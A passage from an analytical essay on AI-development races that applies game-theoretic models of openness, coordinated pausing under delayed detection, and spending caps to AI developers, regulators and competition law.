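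At m = 6, a state has a 65 per cent chance of winning if it leads by 0.1, which is a tenth of what it would gain by going from full safety to none. As m grows without limit, the risk in the example approaches about 49.5 per cent with either kind of knowledge, so openness does almost no harm there even in an extremely decisive race. Openness does more harm with other values, as the gap between 33 and 42 per cent shows.

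Gan's model uses a similar formula, in which each month of lead multiplies a laboratory's odds against a rival by about 1.08. At that rate, dropping all precautions would have to put a laboratory 80 months ahead to match m = 6. Even the slow takeoff in Gan's model is shorter than that, so on his figures openness would make the race safer, though the monthly rate is only an assumption.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their argument with four historical cases. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted about his country's production of long-range missiles, and the US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States responded by building missiles quickly, and by 1961 it had 40 to the Soviet Union's four. The launch of the Sputnik satellite, a public demonstration by a close rival, also sped up the American space programme.

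The other two cases involved less racing. South Africa built nuclear weapons in secret without provoking its rivals, and most countries that know they are far behind the nuclear powers have chosen not to compete. These cases fit the model, but four hand-picked examples can't test it. The missile case does suggest that a false claim can do more harm than silence, which is a reason to verify any spending figures developers publish.

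### Stopping when a rival can see it

In January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said "I think so" when asked whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, agreed but said an enforceable deal would be very hard to reach. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) quote this exchange and ask what would make coordination possible.

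In the model, two firms advance at the same speed until each decides to stop for good. A firm's profits rise with its own technology and fall with its rival's. While either firm is still advancing, a disaster could end both firms' profits. Once both have stopped, this risk disappears and they keep earning money from what they have built.

If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, neither advances beyond a certain ceiling. They reach it when the risk of disaster first equals the rate at which a firm could raise its profits by advancing while its rival stood still. For example, if another month of progress would raise profits by 4 per cent, and the risk starts at 1 per cent a month and doubles every year, the firms reach the ceiling after two years.

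At the ceiling, a firm whose rival has stopped prefers to stop too. Each firm can therefore stop without a contract, because it knows the other will see this and follow. Seeing each other stop lets competing firms avoid the worst outcome, but they may still go further than a monopolist would. In the example, the probability of disaster within the two years is still about 41 per cent. If a firm with no rival in the race could gain only 2 per cent a month, it would stop after one year, when the cumulative risk was 16 per cent.

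### What if the news arrives late?

A firm that stops before its rival notices falls behind while the danger continues. If detection takes too long, both firms may race forever because neither gains by stopping alone. With faster detection they eventually stop, but each would rather the other stop first, so they can go past the ceiling. Fudenberg and Koh prove that once detection is fast enough, the expected overshoot shrinks roughly in proportion to the detection delay.

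The numerical example has no unit of time, but its discount rate of 0.1 would be reasonable for a year. If the unit is a year, a firm's own progress raises its profits at a rate of 50 per cent a year, its rival's progress cuts them at 25 per cent, and the chance of disaster within a year of racing is 63 per cent. Racing forever is possible only if a rival takes more than 15 years on average to notice that the other firm has stopped. If noticing takes a week on average, the expected overshoot is at most five months, and if it takes a day, at most 15 days.

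Those results assume that each firm knows its rival is rational, meaning that it will stop when stopping pays. Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that a rival might instead be a type that never stops. There are three zones of trust:

- With low trust, rational firms race forever, because a firm that stops is too unlikely to be followed.
- With medium trust, they may either stop together immediately or race forever, since neither will stop first.
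- With high trust, stopping first can pay, and racing forever becomes less likely as trust rises.

As detection gets faster, firms can lose the incentive to stop early and then regain it. When news is slow, a firm that waits for proof that its rival has stopped may face a long period of danger, so it prefers to stop at the same time as its rival. Somewhat faster news makes waiting less dangerous, and if both firms wait, neither stops. With still faster news, a firm can stop first and expect a rational rival to follow soon. If each firm in the example gives its rival a 10 per cent chance of being rational, the firms no longer stop together once the average delay falls below 18 months. Stopping first becomes worthwhile when the delay falls below ten months.

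Anthropic's accounts for January to June 2026 became public on 26 October, so a stop during those months would have shown up about seven months later on average. The accounts for July to September became public on 2 November, an average delay of 2.6 months. A meter might report a stop within days. The next table applies these delays to the example, on the generous assumption that the accounts would reveal a stop at all.

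| Average delay | Rational firms always race if the chance that a rival is rational is below | Highest probability that two rational firms race forever, if that chance is 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 7.5% | 100%, though they could also stop together |
| 1 year | 11.1% | 100% |
| 7 months (half-yearly accounts) | 8.4% | 67% |
| 2.6 months (quarterly accounts) | 6.1% | 34% |
| 1 week (a meter) | 4.8% | 21% |

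These thresholds are low because the assumed danger is high. Racing forever is worth only about 14 months of current profits to a firm, compared with ten years of profits for stopping together. Some trust is needed even with instant detection, and the amount would rise from 4.7 to 13 per cent if the yearly chance of disaster were 45 per cent instead of 63.

### Spending, capability and stopping

The models' results differ partly because rivals can see different things in each one. A developer's accounts show its spending, but the arguments for openness mostly depend on rivals seeing how capable it is or seeing it stop.

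| What rivals can see | Effect in the models | Would accounts show it? |
|---|---|---|
| Spending | Three or more firms that commit money in turn spend more in total (Hinnosaar) | Yes, after a delay |
| Capability | Safer if luck matters, and can be more dangerous if a small lead is decisive (Emery-Xu and colleagues) | Only roughly |
| Stopping | Limits the race if news is fast and trust is sufficient (Fudenberg and Koh) | Poorly |

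A developer could stop its research without reducing its total spending. Anthropic, for example, must pay for much of its cloud capacity whether or not it uses it. If it ended all research and used the chips to serve customers, its compute bill could stay the same. Conversely, a developer whose new data centre was late might spend less without intending to slow down.

Rivals can also learn about each other's capabilities by testing released models. Spending figures add the most information when a developer is working on something it hasn't released, but they can't show whether that work is succeeding.

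A stop is also easier to reverse than Fudenberg and Koh assume. A developer that keeps its chips and staff could resume research the next day. Fudenberg and Koh note that the ceiling no longer applies if firms can restart, although the threat of a restart might also persuade rivals to stop earlier. Rivals would therefore need continuing evidence that a developer had not resumed research.

### When a cap raises spending

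Che and Gale (1998), in *Caps on Political Lobbying*, showed that a limit on each competitor's spending can raise rather than reduce the total in an all-pay auction, where the highest spender always wins. They were studying lobbyists but noted that a limit on research spending could also raise the total and bring an innovation sooner.

In the earlier example, winning is worth $100 billion to the stronger firm and $50 billion to the weaker. Without a cap, together they spend $37.5 billion on average. The weaker firm often spends nothing because the stronger one can always outspend it.

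Now suppose that a regulator caps each firm's spending at $24 billion. If both spend the full amount, they tie and each has an even chance of winning. The stronger firm expects

$50 billion − $24 billion = $26 billion,

and the weaker firm expects

$25 billion − $24 billion = $1 billion.

Neither firm can spend more, and a firm that spent less would certainly lose. Both therefore spend $24 billion, and the total rises to $48 billion. The cap stops the stronger firm from outspending its rival, which gives the weaker firm a reason to spend up to the limit.

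| Cap on each firm ($ billion) | Expected total ($ billion) | Stronger firm's chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.5 | 75% |
| 40 | 37.5 | 75% |
| 24 | 48 | 50% |
| 18.75 | 37.5 | 50% |
| 10 | 20 | 50% |

A cap reduces the total here only if it is below $18.75 billion, the two firms' average spending without a cap. A cap between $25 billion and $50 billion prevents the largest budgets but leaves the expected total unchanged.

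New competitors could raise total spending under a cap. Suppose a third firm values winning at $45 billion. Without a cap, it would spend nothing, because only the two firms that value the prize most take part. With a cap of $14 billion, all three can profitably spend the maximum, for a total of $42 billion. If only two firms competed, the same cap would cut the total to $28 billion.

Caps work much better when the firms are equally matched. If winning is worth $100 billion to both firms, they spend $100 billion in total without a cap and $48 billion with a cap of $24 billion per firm. Caps also work better when luck partly decides the winner. In Tullock's lottery, if winning is worth $100 billion to one firm and $50 billion to the other, they spend $33.3 billion in total without a cap. A cap of $15 billion per firm lowers the total to $27.4 billion, although the weaker firm spends slightly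 more. In that lottery, any cap low enough to constrain the stronger firm reduces the total.

Even in an all-pay auction, whether a cap perversely raises spending depends on how the contest treats a tie. *Politician preferences and caps on political lobbying* (2006) found that if the politician who awards the prize prefers one lobbyist's position, tightening a binding cap always reduces expected spending. Customers might similarly stay with an established developer when its rival's model is only equally good. A regulator would therefore need to know how evenly matched the developers were and how decisive a small lead was to predict the effect of a moderate cap. It would need less information for a very tight cap, but developers would have more reason to evade one.

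### Fines, substitutes and better software

A cap enforced by a fine may not reduce developers' total costs. In a 2006 reply to critics, Che and Gale accept Kaplan and Wettstein's result that a cap does not change total costs if firms can exceed it by paying a fine that rises gradually. Suppose the cap is $20 billion and the fine is one dollar for each dollar above it. A firm willing to pay $30 billion in all would spend $25 billion on the race and $5 billion on the fine. Its rival would make the same calculation, so the firm willing to pay more would still win.

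The fine would still cut the firm's compute purchases from $30 billion to $25 billion, which could slow AI development even though the firm's total spending was unchanged. A fine may therefore be useful to a regulator that wants to slow research, but it would not stop companies from wasting money.

Developers could also switch to whatever the cap doesn't cover. Che and Gale show that if the stronger competitor relies more on money, limiting money can make the two more evenly matched and raise their combined costs, including the cost of other efforts they substitute for money. A developer facing a limit on compute might hire more researchers or buy more data, and one facing a limit only on training might move research into inference.

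Better software weakens any fixed limit. If the compute needed for a given result halves every year, a developer whose research compute stays the same could do eight times as much after three years. A regulator would have to halve the cap every year to offset this, and it would need to measure the improvement in software to know whether that was enough. Changing chip prices are a further problem for a cap in dollars.

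Limiting the share of compute used for research avoids the problem of chip prices but not the problem of better software. Gan's common rule sets this kind of limit, but it requires a reliable division between research and other work, which outsiders don't have.

### Competition law, secrets and rivals abroad

Competitors that exchange information about their costs risk breaking competition law, because they could use it to limit competition. Until 2023, American authorities had guidance on when such exchanges were generally safe. It was meant for hospitals, but other industries also used it. A third party had to collect the data, and the data had to be more than three months old. At least five firms had to contribute to each published figure, and none could account for more than a quarter of it. A figure for the total compute of the five leading American developers would have failed the last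 condition, because OpenAI has about 28 per cent of that total, according to Epoch AI's estimates.

Such safeguards also make the data less useful to a developer deciding whether to stop. Competition authorities prefer old, combined data that doesn't identify anyone, but the developer needs recent information about a particular rival.

An agreement to limit research is even riskier, even if it benefits the public. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million after finding that they had agreed with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond the legal minimum. A law that required the disclosure or set the limit could reduce this risk, because developers would be obeying a rule instead of making a private agreement. Companies listed on a stock exchange are already legally required to publish their costs.

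Trade secrets create a similar conflict. A rival could learn from detailed records of research compute which methods a developer considered promising. A regulator could keep the records confidential, but then rivals would not see when a developer stopped. As a compromise, the regulator could quickly announce whether each developer had stayed within an agreed limit, without publishing the amounts. Rivals would know whether the others were keeping to the limit, but not how capable their unreleased models were. The reliability of the announcement would depend on the regulator's measurements.

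Foreign rivals are a harder problem because a national cap may not bind them. Suppose the firm with the $100 billion prize faces a cap of $24 billion and the firm with the $50 billion prize has no cap. In an all-pay auction, the uncapped firm wins 94 per cent of the time because it can always spend slightly more than $24 billion. It would win only 25 per cent of the time if neither firm had a cap. The cap reduces expected total spending from $37.5 billion to about $26.9 billion, but a government that cares who wins might not consider the reduction worthwhile.

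This example assumes that the foreign firm can get enough money and chips. MiniMax and Z.ai spend far less than Anthropic, so an American cap well above their budgets wouldn't immediately put them ahead. Larger Chinese companies have more money, and a tight cap would give them more reason to spend it. A cap that covered both countries would give neither an advantage, but it would need the kind of verification that Ansari expects to take years to build.

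### What would a pause measure?

The pause that Hassabis and Amodei discussed would depend on rivals stopping too, which fits Fudenberg and Koh's model better than a spending limit does. But supporting a pause in principle doesn't settle what developers would have to stop. Judging by OpenAI's 2024 spending, a ban on large final training runs would leave most research compute untouched. A ban on new releases would let developers keep improving their models in private. A limit on all research compute would come closest to slowing development, but outsiders can't yet measure that compute reliably.

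The safety controls and audits in the White House Accord of September 2026 don't require anyone to measure research compute or spending, or to tell rivals when a developer slows down. An auditor could confirm that every safety control was working even as the developer doubled its research.

The auditors could still become useful if the companies or a government expanded their role. They could check a developer's declared research compute against its job records and its suppliers' bills, then report each month whether it had kept to a limit. These reports would come sooner than quarterly accounts and reveal less to competitors. The arrangement would also test Amodei's concern about enforcement, because a developer could see whether its rivals accepted the same inspections before slowing down itself.
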